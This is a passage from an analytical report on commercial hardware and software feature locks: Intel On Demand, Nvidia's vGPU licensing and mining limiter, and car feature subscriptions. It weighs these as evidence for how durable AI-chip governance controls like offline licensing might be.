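Linux still supported the lock well into 2026. The kernel's *Intel x86 Platform Specific Drivers* listed the On Demand driver as an option in May. The kernel change log for Intel's drivers shows no removal between June 10 and September 4, by which time developers were working on version 7.3. The driver's presence is weak evidence of Intel's intentions, because a small driver takes little work to maintain and some people still own the processors it serves.

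Features that nobody bought also stay locked. Intel could issue firmware that unlocks every feature, but it has no obvious reason to. It would have to write and test the update and would gain only goodwill. Customers who had paid for the same features might ask for refunds.

### Why Intel may have dropped it

Buyers' resentment is the most obvious explanation, but it probably matters only when they can act on it, since resentment alone has not stopped Intel from selling locked chips. Tom's Hardware describes server buyers' main complaint as having to pay twice for circuits that were already in the processor they owned. People said almost the same about the $50 card in 2010, and Intel still went on to build On Demand. Buyers also resented the 486SX, which sold well.

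Some of Intel's customers could switch to AMD without rewriting their programs, because AMD's server processors run the same software. AMD could compete with Intel's accelerators without copying them, by selling a processor that did the whole job well enough for the price. McAfee's theory predicts trouble for a lock in a market this competitive. The timing weakens this explanation, though, because AMD was already a serious competitor in servers when Intel began work on On Demand, and this did not deter Intel.

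Large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google had even more leverage. They buy processors in huge numbers and can negotiate which features are switched on before delivery. They also rent out computing by the hour, and would be reluctant to let a supplier meter the same machines. None of them is among Intel's six providers, which fits the idea that On Demand never reached the biggest part of the market. This is weak evidence, though, because a cloud company would have no reason to be on the list if it had negotiated for fully enabled chips or had no use for the accelerators.

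The products themselves may also have been a problem, because software has to be written to use an accelerator and programmers have less reason to do that when only some servers have it unlocked. Locking the accelerators could therefore reduce demand for them. IBM avoids this problem because an extra mainframe processor does the same work as the ones already running. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is also replacing one of its products, SGX, with a newer technology called TDX, but that plan concerns later processors and can't explain why On Demand stalled in 2024.

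Intel's restructuring is the explanation for dropping On Demand that best fits the dates. The company was cutting staff and spending in 2024 and 2025, the driver stopped gaining functions in the spring of 2024, and the repository closed along with many others. But a company short of money doesn't usually close a program that brings in a lot of it. Cost-cutting explains why Intel looked hard at its smaller projects, and poor income would explain why it dropped this one. Intel has published no sales figures for On Demand, so this is an inference, but it requires fewer assumptions than the idea that Intel gave up a profitable lock to please its critics.

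### How little income it takes to lose

A lock on a side feature can lose money even if people buy licenses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Intel makes a profit of $1,000 on each server processor and $100 on each license, and that one owner in ten buys a license. For every 1,000 processors, the licenses bring in 100 × $100 = $10,000. If the lock leads ten would-be buyers to choose AMD, Intel loses 10 × $1,000 = $10,000, which cancels the gain. (This assumes that those ten would not have bought licenses.) Intel would still have to pay for the driver, the license servers and the staff who run them.

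Intel also had a simpler way than the lock to charge for features. It has long sold different models of the same processor family at different prices, with some features permanently off in the cheaper ones. Tom's Hardware notes that On Demand was for customers who wanted accelerators without buying a higher-tier model at the outset. After Intel dropped the licenses, it could still charge more for the better models. It needed the licensing system only to earn money from customers who changed their minds after buying or preferred to pay by use.

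Intel's On Demand had most of the parts that offline licensing needs, already working in servers, but about three years after its launch Intel seems to have decided that they were not worth adding to new processors. This weakens the persistence argument's claim that income will keep chipmakers using such technology. They can keep charging different prices for different chips without keeping any way to change a chip after it is sold, and only the ability to change it later is useful to a regulator.

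However, Intel added this lock to sell upgrades, and no public mandate required it. An AI chipmaker that had already built governance hooks to comply with a law would not face the same development costs, so it might keep them even if the income was too small to have justified building them. Intel also later revived the idea, and was writing drivers for a more elaborate version ten years after the Upgrade Service ended.

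Intel could also let On Demand lapse quietly because its customers' processors needed nothing further from the company. Ending a program of recurring licenses would have been harder.

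## Nvidia: virtual GPU licenses and the mining limiter

Nvidia runs a licensing system that, unlike Intel's, keeps working long after the sale. Since 2015 it has required a license for certain uses of its data-center GPUs, and the computers that use them have to keep borrowing licenses from a server. In 2021 Nvidia put a different kind of lock on its gaming cards, which slowed them down when they mined cryptocurrency. Nobody could pay to remove that lock, and Nvidia dropped it in October 2022 but still runs the licensing system.

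### How several machines share one GPU

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one. A company can run dozens of them on a single server and give each employee a desktop that works over the network. A program called a hypervisor manages the virtual machines and divides the server's processors and memory among them. Nvidia's virtual GPU software does something similar for graphics hardware. According to Nvidia, it runs on a physical GPU in a server and creates virtual GPUs for several virtual machines to share.

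Nvidia's *GRID Licensing* (2016) lists the virtual GPU sizes available on the Tesla M60, an early card for this purpose. They ranged from 512 to 8,192 megabytes of memory. An administrator could give one person a whole GPU's memory or split it among eight people, with 1,024 megabytes each.

In *pass-through* mode, the hypervisor gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine. In a *bare-metal* system, programs run directly on the server without a virtual machine. Nvidia's licensing rules depend on which arrangement the customer uses, so the same chip may need a license on one server and not on another.

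### How a machine borrows a license

Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software Quick Start Guide* explains how a customer sets up the licenses:

1. The customer opens an account on Nvidia's licensing website, where the licenses it has bought appear as a pool.
2. It chooses where to keep them. The Cloud License Service runs on Nvidia's website, while the Delegated License Service runs on a server in the customer's own data center.
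3. An administrator downloads a *client configuration token* and copies it to each virtual machine. This file directs the machine to the right license server. It is not itself a license, and by default it lasts 12 years.
4. When the virtual machine starts, it contacts the server and borrows a license. It returns the license when it shuts down, so that another machine can use it.

Customers can also arrange for a machine to borrow a license when someone logs in and return it when they log out. A company with 500 employees would then need only 300 licenses if no more than 300 of them worked at once. For machines that can't reach a server, Nvidia offers a license file that an administrator installs by hand. Nvidia warns that this takes extra work, because someone also has to return the license when the machine shuts down.

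A borrowed license expires unless the machine renews it. Nvidia's *Licensing*, a guide for AI customers, includes a sample report, dated June 17, 2025, from a virtual machine using an H100. The machine's license expires the next day. If a licensed machine loses contact with Nvidia's cloud service, it keeps running at full speed for seven days by default, and then starts to slow down. Customers who run their own license server can change that period. The allowance in Petrie's example of offline licensing would last a similar time, a little under six days, but Petrie's chip would count the work it had done, whereas Nvidia's software measures how long the machine has been out of contact.

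### What happens without a license

Nvidia used to restrict unlicensed machines from the moment they started. In 2016, an unlicensed virtual GPU on a Tesla M6 or M60 could draw only three frames per second, about a tenth of what smooth video needs. It also had a low screen resolution and limited access to the GPU's resources, which stopped some programs from working properly.

Nvidia later became more lenient, adding a grace period in release 11.0 of its virtual GPU software (*Virtual GPU Software R450 for Microsoft Windows Server Release Notes*). According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for release 16, an unlicensed machine starts at full speed and slows down in two steps. The restrictions also affect CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations, including AI, on a GPU.

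| Time since the machine started | Frame rate | CUDA |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full | Full speed |
| After 20 minutes | At most 15 frames per second | Slower |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second | Stops working |

A newer version of the guide keeps the 20-minute and 24-hour deadlines but no longer gives the frame rates. The final restrictions seem to be the same, since a current Nvidia help page, *About GRID Licensing Reference*, still lists a limit of three frames per second and no CUDA.

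The rule is stricter for AI work, which uses a product Nvidia calls "vGPU for Compute". An unlicensed machine has only one grace period. After 20 minutes, its computing performance drops to what Nvidia describes as an idle level, and it returns to full speed as soon as the machine gets a license.

Of the commercial locks considered so far, Nvidia's virtual GPU license comes closest to the throttle a chip regulator would want. An Nvidia customer without a license can lose nearly all of a virtual GPU's computing power, whereas an IBM customer whose temporary license expires keeps the processors it bought, and an Intel customer without a license loses only an accelerator. Petrie's chip would be stricter still, with no grace period.

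The grace period makes commercial sense because a paying customer's license server may be slow or down when employees arrive for work, and Nvidia would lose goodwill by slowing their machines as a result. A regulator, however, would see any period of unrestricted use as a gap in the control.

### From the Tesla M60 to AI Enterprise

Nvidia began charging separately for virtual GPUs, which it had previously included with the hardware. According to Nvidia, its older GRID K1 and K2 cards could run them without a license, while the Tesla M6 and M60 needed one. The first version of the licensing guide dates from September 1, 2015.

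The license charge somewhat supports the persistence argument's claim that makers find ways to charge for functions they have already built. But it is not the best test, because Nvidia had built virtual GPUs to attract business customers from the start, and because it applied the charge to new cards and let owners of the K1 and K2 continue as before.

The licensing system has since spread from office desktops to AI. Nvidia now sells vGPU for Compute as part of AI Enterprise, a collection of software for companies that run AI on its GPUs. Nvidia's *Overview* lists what customers get only by buying AI Enterprise, including virtual GPUs, ready-made programs for deploying AI models, versions of Nvidia's software that it keeps stable and secure for longer, and technical support.

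Nvidia's *Pricing* gives AI Enterprise's list price as $4,500 per GPU for one year, so a company with 1,000 GPUs would pay $4.5 million a year. The table shows what that company would pay over five years under each plan.

| Plan | List price per GPU | 1,000 GPUs for five years |
|---|---|---|
| One-year subscription, bought five times | $4,500 each time | $22.5 million |
| Five-year subscription | $18,000 | $18 million |
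| Perpetual license with five years of support | $22,500 | $22.5 million |
| Hourly license in a public cloud, used nonstop | $1 an hour | $43.8 million |

The hourly price suits occasional users. At $1 an hour, using one GPU continuously for 4,500 hours, or just over half a year, costs as much as a one-year subscription. Universities and young companies in Nvidia's support programs can pay a quarter of the list price for subscriptions and perpetual licenses. At that rate, subscriptions for 1,000 GPUs would cost $1.125 million a year. Large customers may well negotiate discounts too, so the list price is an upper estimate of what they pay.

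A perpetual license costs as much as five one-year subscriptions and doesn't expire. But a virtual GPU still has to obtain its license when the machine starts, so the owner, unlike an Intel customer with a one-time license, continues to depend on a working license system.

Nvidia includes a five-year subscription to AI Enterprise with each H100 PCIe, H100 NVL and H200 NVL, which are GPUs on cards for standard servers. The customer activates the subscription with the card's serial number and can't move it to a server that doesn't contain the card. The five years start 90 days after Nvidia ships the card to the server maker, whether or not the customer has activated the subscription.

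Because the card comes with the subscription, Nvidia collects no separate fee for the first five years, though the card's price may cover some of the cost. During that time, the customer can build its systems around the software. When the subscription ends, the customer has to decide whether to pay up to $4,500 a year to renew it for a GPU that may no longer be among the fastest. Subscriptions for cards that shipped in 2023 will end in 2028, so it is too early to know how many owners will renew.

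Nvidia has also stopped including the license with some of its machines. Its DGX systems, which are complete AI servers, came with AI Enterprise when they used Hopper chips such as the H100. Buyers of DGX systems with the newer Blackwell chips have to buy it separately, at a list price of $36,000 a year for a server with eight GPUs. Nvidia may have lowered the hardware price to make up for this, but it is at least willing to charge separately for software it used to bundle.

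### Which uses need a license, and what checks it

AI Enterprise is optional for many of the companies that own Nvidia's AI chips. Nvidia requires a license for every GPU in a server that hosts any of the AI Enterprise software, but a company that runs its own programs on bare-metal servers and uses none of that software does not need a license. Developers who train the largest AI models usually use whole GPUs and have engineers who write or adapt their own software, so they have little need for virtual GPUs.

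Nvidia's software enforces the license requirement for some uses, while for others Nvidia relies on the license agreement alone. The table combines these rules with the ones for AI Enterprise.

| Use of the GPU | License | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual GPU for office desktops or professional graphics | Required | Software |
| Virtual GPU for AI and other computing | Required | Software |
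| Whole GPU for professional 3D graphics | Required | Software |
| Whole GPU for ordinary office programs | Required | Contract only |
| Whole GPU with AI Enterprise software | Required | Mostly contract, it appears |
| Whole GPU for computing with none of Nvidia's licensed software | Not required | Nothing to enforce |

The fifth row is less certain than the others. Nvidia describes software enforcement of AI Enterprise only for virtual GPUs, which suggests that it relies on the contract elsewhere.

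Nvidia may rely partly on trust even for a use that its software checks. One type of virtual GPU lets several people use the same virtual machine, and the contract requires a license for each of them. The software requires only one, so if 20 people share the machine, the other 19 licenses depend on the customer's honesty. For uses where only the contract requires a license, Nvidia's diagnostic tool reports that the product is licensed even when nobody has borrowed a license.

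Contracts work well enough with ordinary businesses. A bank wants technical support and security updates, has auditors, and wants to avoid being sued by Nvidia. A smuggler who used a shell company to obtain AI chips would have none of these reasons to comply.

### Why a lock in a driver is weaker than one in a chip

Nvidia's virtual GPU lock depends largely on drivers and other programs that run on the customer's own server, where the customer's administrators decide what to install. Nvidia's mining limiter also used a driver. When Nvidia announced the limiter, AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (2021) explained that one person who breaks such a lock can share the altered driver with everyone else. The article compared the limiter to DRM in a driver, which it noted had not lasted well in the past.

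A lock in a chip is harder to remove than one in a driver because the owner cannot edit the circuits. Intel On Demand checked each license inside the processor, so changing the Linux driver would not have produced a valid license. Petrie's 2025 design would go further by putting the check in thousands of places on the chip. Firmware protected by a root of trust falls between a driver and a circuit because only the maker can change it.

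Another, simpler problem for a government is that someone who loses an Nvidia license for virtual GPUs could run the same chips on bare metal, where ordinary computing needs no license. Nvidia has publicly opposed building kill switches into its chips, and this licensing system is not one, because it can stop a virtual machine from using the GPU but leaves the GPU itself working.

Nvidia's records might be more useful to a government than the lock. Customers need an account to get licenses, and those who activate a bundled subscription give Nvidia the card's serial number. The records could help show who has a particular chip. They would help least with smuggled chips, because the owners could leave the subscription unused.

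### How much of the income depends on the lock

The list price of AI Enterprise can't be treated as lock-dependent revenue, because customers also pay for support, updates and other software, and many would keep paying if Nvidia removed the license check. If customers stopped paying for one GPU in ten, to use an invented figure, Nvidia would lose $450,000 of the $4.5 million a year it collects on 1,000 GPUs at list price. Nvidia doesn't publish the figures needed for a real estimate.

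Nvidia relies on the contract alone for some uses, which suggests that it can collect at least some license fees without a technical check. If it thought most customers would cheat, it would have a strong reason to add one. The check probably matters most for customers who would otherwise buy too few licenses, whether on purpose or because nobody was counting.

Still, Nvidia has maintained this system for more than 11 years, and last updated its licensing guide on November 5, 2026. It replaced the older license servers with its current system, and required existing customers to switch when they adopted release 15.0. Nvidia probably wouldn't have made customers install a new version of the lock if it wanted to let the lock lapse.

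Virtual GPU licensing has lasted longer than Intel On Demand, perhaps because it has three advantages. Customers are buying software that Nvidia has to keep improving, so they have less reason to feel they are paying twice for the same circuits. The license also covers work that many companies do every day, while Intel's accelerators helped with narrower tasks. And a company that has written its programs for CUDA can't easily switch to another maker's GPUs. These advantages make resentment and competition less of a threat to Nvidia than they were to Intel, but they don't prove that the lock itself is profitable.

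This lock would also be harder for Nvidia to abandon than On Demand was for Intel. If Nvidia just shut down its cloud license service, its paying customers' machines would begin to slow down a week later, so it would first have to release software without the check or give every customer a license that needed no server.

### Why Nvidia slowed down its gaming cards

Until September 2022, people could use GPUs to *mine* Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency. Their computers competed to do huge numbers of calculations called hashes, which helped verify transactions, and miners earned new currency in return. A GPU's *hash rate* is the number of these calculations it can do each second. When Ethereum's price rose, miners bought gaming GPUs in bulk, and gamers struggled to find any.

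Nvidia had dealt with the same problem in an earlier boom. *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. During 2017 the price of Ethereum's currency rose from under $10 to nearly $800. Nvidia's senior managers wanted to profit from miners' demand while protecting the supply of cards for gamers, so the company launched separate processors for mining. But miners kept buying gaming cards too, and the SEC found that Nvidia had failed to tell investors how much of its growth came from cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

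During the next mining boom, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that a new gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half its normal speed. The driver would detect signs of Ethereum's mining calculations and slow the card down. Nvidia said the aim was to get the cards "in the hands of gamers".

Wuebbling also announced a new line of Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMPs). They had no display outputs, so nobody could plug in a monitor and play games on them. This also improved airflow, which let miners pack the cards closer together. Their chips did not meet the specifications for gaming cards, so according to Wuebbling, the CMPs would not reduce the supply for gamers.

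In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to new copies of three faster cards. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling promised that sellers would label them "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, so that buyers would not expect the speed of the original versions. Nvidia did not slow down cards that people already owned.

Nvidia had commercial reasons for the limiter besides the one it gave publicly. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, pointed out that the mining cards sold for higher prices. He also noted that miners tend to sell their gaming cards when a boom ends, as they did in 2018, which hurts sales of new ones. A mining card with no display output is of little use to a gamer, so reselling it would not hurt those sales. Dvorak had suspected Intel of trying to prevent a similar glut of second-hand 486 chips.

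McAfee's theory of damaged goods suggests why the limiter was attractive. It didn't affect gamers, because games don't use Ethereum's calculations, but it cut a miner's profit by more than half. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a card earns $6 a day from mining and uses $1 of electricity. At half speed it earns $3, so if the electricity bill stays the same, the daily profit falls from $5 to $2. A lock that hurts one group of customers this much while barely affecting the other is a good way to separate them, if it works.

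### How the limiter failed

The mining limiter did not work for long. According to Digital Trends' *Nvidia just took a big step toward fixing its nightmarish GPU supply*, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without the restriction, and RTX 3060 owners could remove the limit almost at once. Smith called this an "unforced error" and described its effect as partial.

Nvidia responded by using the card's firmware. Smith reported that the revised cards required a minimum driver version, so owners could not use older drivers that lacked the limiter. A governance control built into a driver would need the same protection.

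The stronger version slowed miners down for a while, but they found ways around it too. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) concluded that people could eventually avoid most or all of its effect. The miners were people with a financial motive, time, and easy access to the hardware, not governments or well-funded spies, and a workaround found by a few could help all the rest. This is close to what Rohlf worried a shared flaw in AI chips would allow.

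Mining was also easier to detect than dangerous AI training might be. Smith explained that Ethereum mining reads from memory in an unusual, almost entirely random pattern, so a driver can easily distinguish it from games and other computing. A limiter meant to stop dangerous AI training would have to distinguish it from permitted training that uses much the same calculations. Offline licensing avoids this problem.

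### What Nvidia earned from mining cards

Nobody could buy an unlock for an LHR card, so the limiter brought in no money directly. The closest thing to income from it was revenue from mining cards bought by people who would otherwise have used gaming cards. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* gives total mining card revenue of $550 million for fiscal 2022, along with separate figures for the third and fourth quarters. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* gives the figure for the first quarter of fiscal 2022, and subtracting these three quarters from the total gives the figure for the second quarter.

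| Period (approximate) | Revenue from mining cards |
|---|---|
| February to April 2021 | $155 million |
| May to July 2021 | $266 million |
| August to October 2021 | $105 million |
| November 2021 to January 2022 | $24 million |
| February to April 2022 | "Nominal" |

The $550 million was about 2% of Nvidia's $26.9 billion revenue for the year. Only part of the $550 million can have depended on the limiter, because some miners would have bought the special cards anyway, since these were efficient and gaming cards were scarce. If the chips really were unfit for gaming cards, then with or without a limiter, Nvidia was also making money from parts it might otherwise have thrown away.

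The timing suggests that the limiter did little for sales of mining cards. By early 2022, Nvidia reported that nearly all the current-generation desktop gaming cards it was shipping were LHR models. If the limiter had been driving miners to mining cards, sales of those cards should have held up as unrestricted gaming cards disappeared from shops. Instead, mining-card sales fell by 91% between the middle of 2021 and the end of January 2022, even though Ethereum's price reached a then-record high in November 2021. Miners may have found the limiter too easy to avoid, or preferred cards they could later sell to gamers.

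The limiter may still have helped Nvidia in ways that don't appear in these figures and that outsiders can't measure. Gamers who could find a card might stay loyal to the company, and a smaller stock of used cards would help it sell the next generation.

### Why Nvidia removed it

On September 15, 2022, Ethereum stopped using mining to verify transactions. About four weeks later, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that Nvidia's latest driver no longer contained the limiter. Nvidia had not mentioned the change in its release notes. PC Gamer checked by mining Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency mined in nearly the same way, on an RTX 3080 Ti. The new driver raised the card's hash rate by about 37%, from 75 million to more than 103 million hashes per second.

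TechPowerUp thought Nvidia was trying to clear its stock of older cards by making them attractive to miners. PC Gamer found this implausible because mining had been a poor business for much of the year and few miners were left to buy them. It estimated that a card would need about 600 million hashes per second to come close to breaking even on Ethereum Classic, nearly six times the unlocked card's rate.

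A better explanation is that Nvidia lacked revenue that depended on the lock, but this doesn't fit the dates perfectly. Income from mining cards had almost disappeared by April 2022, yet Nvidia kept the limiter for at least another five months. The limiter's failure doesn't explain the timing either. Miners had been getting around it well before October, and Nvidia had responded to the first failure by strengthening the lock and putting it on more cards.

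The end of Ethereum mining best fits the timing of the limiter's removal, and it would have been reason enough on its own. There was almost no mining left to limit, yet Nvidia's engineers still had to maintain the limiter in every new driver. The lack of income from unlocks helps explain why nobody at Nvidia had a reason to object. If the company had sold unlocks for $50, its sales staff might have wanted to keep the system for the next cryptocurrency.

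But the limiter is a poor test of the persistence argument. Nvidia dropped it after Ethereum stopped using mining, which removed both the reason for the limiter and nearly all the customers who would have paid for a faster hash rate. By contrast, if a government ended a licensing rule for AI chips because it no longer thought they were dangerous, companies would still want to use the chips, and the chipmaker could still charge for a license.

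The mining limiter does show that a maker may remove a lock from products it has already sold, even when no law or court order requires it. Intel appears to have left its unsold features locked after losing interest in On Demand, but Nvidia gave owners of LHR cards their full mining speed for free. Nvidia could do this cheaply because it was already sending them regular driver updates.

Nvidia could use the same update method to introduce another limiter. It removed the old one by changing the driver, so it did not need to remove the firmware's ability to require a minimum driver version. Owners could refuse a new limit by keeping an older driver that still worked with their cards. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to get new firmware onto cards that people already owned, which it avoided in 2021 by restricting only newly made cards.

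## Vehicles: features locked by software

Like Nvidia's gaming cards, many cars now receive regular software updates from their makers. Several carmakers have used that connection to sell heating, power, range and driver assistance after a car has left the factory. Some of these charges embarrassed the companies, but Tesla may now bring in about a billion dollars a year by charging for driver assistance.

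### How a car turns on a paid feature

A car contains many small computers, called control units, that each run a part such as the motor or the seats. When a driver buys a locked feature, in an app or on the car's screen, the maker's server typically records the purchase under the driver's account and the car's identity. The server then sends the car a message, or sometimes a software update, and the control unit for that part unlocks the feature. Tesla's *Subscription Agreement* (2026) for Irish customers ties each driver-assistance subscription to one account and one car. If the car needs an update first, Tesla starts billing only after the update is installed.

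If the car had to check with the server every time, a driver without a mobile signal would lose a feature they had paid for. Schwarz, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *KeyVisor*, built a way around this. KeyVisor is a set of extra processor instructions that let software use a secret key without being able to read it. One of the demonstrations is a sport mode that gives a car more motor power and that the driver buys by the use. For a driver who buys ten uses, it works like this:

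1. The maker's server uses attestation to check that it is talking to a protected program on the gateway, the car's main computer. It then sends that program a secret key for sport mode and the number ten.
2. The program passes both to the processor, which returns an encrypted version of the key called a *key handle*. The program erases the original. From then on, software can use the key only by asking the processor, which counts each use.
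3. When the driver selects sport mode, the motor's control unit supplies a *nonce*, a number that it will accept only once.
4. The processor signs the nonce with the protected key, and the gateway sends the result to the motor unit.
5. The motor unit, which knows the same key, checks the signature and turns on the extra power. After ten signatures, the processor refuses to use the handle again.

The car needs a connection only for the first step. The nonce prevents anyone from recording a valid request and sending it again later.

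The motor unit doesn't have to store a separate key for each feature, because it can calculate one from a master key that it shares with the maker:

sport key = KDF(master key ‖ "sport mode")

Here KDF is a function that turns one secret into another, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. This scheme is simple, but a motor unit able to check a license could also create one. If a maker used the same master key in every car, someone who extracted it from one motor unit could switch on sport mode in all the cars. Petrie's offline licensing avoids this weakness by using public keys.

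Schwarz and colleagues assume that attackers may control the car's software but will not tamper physically with the processor. In place of a car, they used a programmable chip in a laboratory, and the motor unit was a program running on it. KeyVisor increased the logic in a small processor core by about 16%, and the share would be lower in a larger one. Its counter works like the meter in offline licensing but counts activations instead of clock cycles. A monthly subscription would be harder to enforce offline because the car would need a clock that the owner could not set back. Schwarz and colleagues suggest adding such a clock later.

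### Heated seats and extra power

*BMW jumps into microtransactions* (Morris, 2022) reported that BMW began selling heated seats by subscription in South Korea in July 2022, at $18 a month, with a heated steering wheel for another $10. BMW extended the subscription to Australia in late October, on the cheapest version of its X1 SUV. More expensive X1s came with working heated seats as standard, according to CarAdvice's *BMW heated seat subscription service ending overseas, Australian plans unclear*.

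The Drive reported that about 90% of BMW's customers ordered heated seats anyway, so BMW could simplify production by putting heaters in every car and letting the remaining drivers pay to unlock them later. But this left few potential buyers, since only about 100 of every 1,000 cars would have locked heaters. If one in five of those owners paid Australia's lifetime price of A$589, BMW would collect 20 × A$589 = A$11,780, or less than A$12 for each car it built. It would also have paid for 100 heaters that it could have left out.

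In September 2023 Pieter Nota, BMW's board member for sales, said the company would stop charging drivers to activate heated seats. From then on, customers could get them only from the factory. Alaniz (2023), in *BMW Heated Seat Subscription Is Dead Due To Low Acceptance Rate*, reported that BMW would keep offering other subscriptions.

BMW ended its heated-seat subscription but kept the ability to charge for features in this way. According to Engadget's *BMW's terrible heated seats subscription*, it planned to concentrate on paid software such as driving assistance, for which it still needs customer accounts, a server and a way to change settings in the car. BMW could use the same system to lock a heater again. A government that wanted to restrict something in a BMW would therefore have lost little when the subscription ended.

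Mercedes-Benz tried to sell faster acceleration as an upgrade that needed no new parts. Fortune (2022) reported in November that owners of its EQE and EQS electric cars were paying $1,200 a year to cut 0.8 to 0.9 seconds from the cars' 0-to-60 mph time. But a Mercedes spokesperson later told The Drive that the company had not let anyone buy the upgrade when it appeared that month. In 2023 Mercedes announced lower prices, starting at $600 a year for the EQE and $900 for the EQS, and added monthly and lifetime options.

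Volkswagen's version attracted attention in August 2025, when Auto Express reported that British owners of the ID.3, a small electric car, had to pay extra for its full power. The upgrade raises the motor's output from 150 to 170 kilowatts, according to T3's *VW is charging a subscription to give this EV extra power*. (Fortune (2025) described the gain as 20 horsepower, but 20 kilowatts is about 27 horsepower.) Owners had been discussing the offer on a British forum a year earlier, so Volkswagen had sold the upgrade for at least a year without much public anger.

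All three carmakers let customers pay once and stop renting.

| Feature | One month | One year | Life of the car | Years of annual payments that equal the lifetime price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW heated seats, Australia | A$29 | A$289 | A$589 | 2.0 |
| Mercedes EQE acceleration | $60 | $600 | $1,950 | 3.3 |
| Mercedes EQS acceleration | $90 | $900 | $2,950 | 3.3 |
| Volkswagen ID.3 power, Britain | £16.50 | £165 | £649 | 3.9 |

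Like IBM's dormant processors, these features are damaged goods, but their prices suggest that the carmakers cared more about being paid than about keeping customers dependent on them. For anyone who keeps an ID.3 for more than four years, buying the upgrade outright is cheaper than subscribing, and Volkswagen attaches a lifetime purchase to the car, so the next owner gets it too. A chip regulator would instead want a license that nobody could buy permanently.

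### Tesla's limited batteries

Tesla began locking batteries years before BMW tried to rent out heated seats. Its Model S 40 had a 60-kilowatt-hour battery that software limited to 40. According to Electrek, this let Tesla sell cars with different ranges without producing as many sizes of battery. Tesla only later offered to unlock the rest for a fee. This is a modest example of a company building a lock for one reason and later charging to remove it, although the first reason was also commercial.

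By 2016 Tesla was selling cars with 75-kilowatt-hour batteries that software limited to 60 or 70. Autoblog (2017) put the price of lifting the limit on the 60-kilowatt-hour versions at $4,500 to $9,000, depending on the model. Tesla gradually stopped selling limited cars, but it kept using the limits for warranty repairs. If a customer's battery failed and Tesla no longer made that size, it could install a larger one and limit it to the old capacity.

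In 2022, this practice led to a dispute over a 2013 Model S. Tesla had replaced the car's 60-kilowatt-hour battery with a 90-kilowatt-hour one some years earlier, and the car had been using the extra capacity. InsideEVs' *Tesla Backtracks On Asking $4.5K To Unlock Model S Range* reports that Tesla called this a configuration error, limited the car to 60 kilowatt-hours, and asked its third owner for $4,500 to restore the 80 miles of range he had lost. Jason Hughes, who runs a Tesla parts business, publicized the case and said the car's logs confirmed it. Tesla backed down after a public outcry.

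Among the vehicle cases, Tesla's battery limit comes closest to the persistence argument's second premise, that makers find ways to use parts already in place to charge customers. Tesla kept the limit after it stopped selling the cars that first used it, and then tried to charge for removing it. However, the few customers it tried to charge could not have brought in enough money to explain why Tesla kept the limit. It probably wanted to avoid giving away a bigger battery with each warranty repair.

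### Features that disappeared when a car was resold

Tesla had already faced complaints about taking features away from used cars. On November 15, 2019, it sold a dealer a 2017 Model S at auction. The car's window sticker listed two driver-assistance packages, Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which together cost $8,000. Three days later, Tesla checked the car's configuration remotely and flagged both packages for removal. A customer named Alec bought the car from the dealer on December 20, and a software update removed the features.

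When Alec complained, Tesla's support staff told him that Full Self-Driving was "not a feature that you had paid for". Jalopnik's *Tesla Remotely Removes Autopilot Features From Customer's Used Tesla Without Any Notice* compared the removal to a carmaker sending a technician to take cruise control out of someone's used car. The dealer said Tesla had also removed a performance package from a used Model X that he had sold to his father-in-law 60 days earlier. Tangermann's *Tesla Returns Autopilot Features to Used Car After Outrage* reports that after Jalopnik's story spread, Tesla gave Alec's features back and called the removal a "miscommunication".

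Alec's case makes the difference between one-time and recurring licenses less clear. Tesla had sold these packages for a single payment but could still remove them because it controlled the car's software updates. A one-time license therefore protects an owner only if the seller can't change the device later, or chooses not to. Products sold this way may offer governments more remote control than their licenses suggest.

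### Full Self-Driving becomes a subscription

Despite its name, the current version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) for customers' cars is a driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. Bloomberg's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026) reported in January that Tesla would stop selling FSD for a one-time fee of $8,000 after February 14 and offer it only by subscription. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Subscriptions* lists the US price as $99 a month. At that rate, a driver would take nearly seven years to spend $8,000.

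Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave no reason for the change, but part of his pay depends on Tesla meeting goals that include 10 million active FSD subscriptions. Selling FSD outright might not help him reach that number, even if it brought in as much money.

Under the Irish contract, Tesla can suspend the service for a missed payment, after giving notice and reasonable time to pay, or if the driver repeatedly ignores warnings to stay attentive. It can also end a subscription with 14 days' notice before the close of a monthly billing period. Subscribers can't transfer the service to someone else without written consent, and they must cancel it before selling the car.

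Tesla's rules for people who bought FSD outright have been less consistent. Electrek criticized Tesla for promoting the last one-time sales with the words "Own It Outright" while saying that FSD would last only "as long as you own it". But Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Transfer Program*, which describes a program that has since closed, promises that FSD moved to a new Tesla would stay with that car when the owner sold it.

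Tesla also uses its control of FSD to enforce public rules. FSD turns off automatically in countries that have not approved it, and the Irish contract forbids customers to interfere with that restriction. Tesla thus uses the same system to collect payment and to limit FSD to places where it is legal. Regulators do not need their own key, but they depend on Tesla to apply the restriction correctly. Tesla has good reason to do so because it wants their permission to sell FSD in more countries.

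### What Tesla earns from the lock

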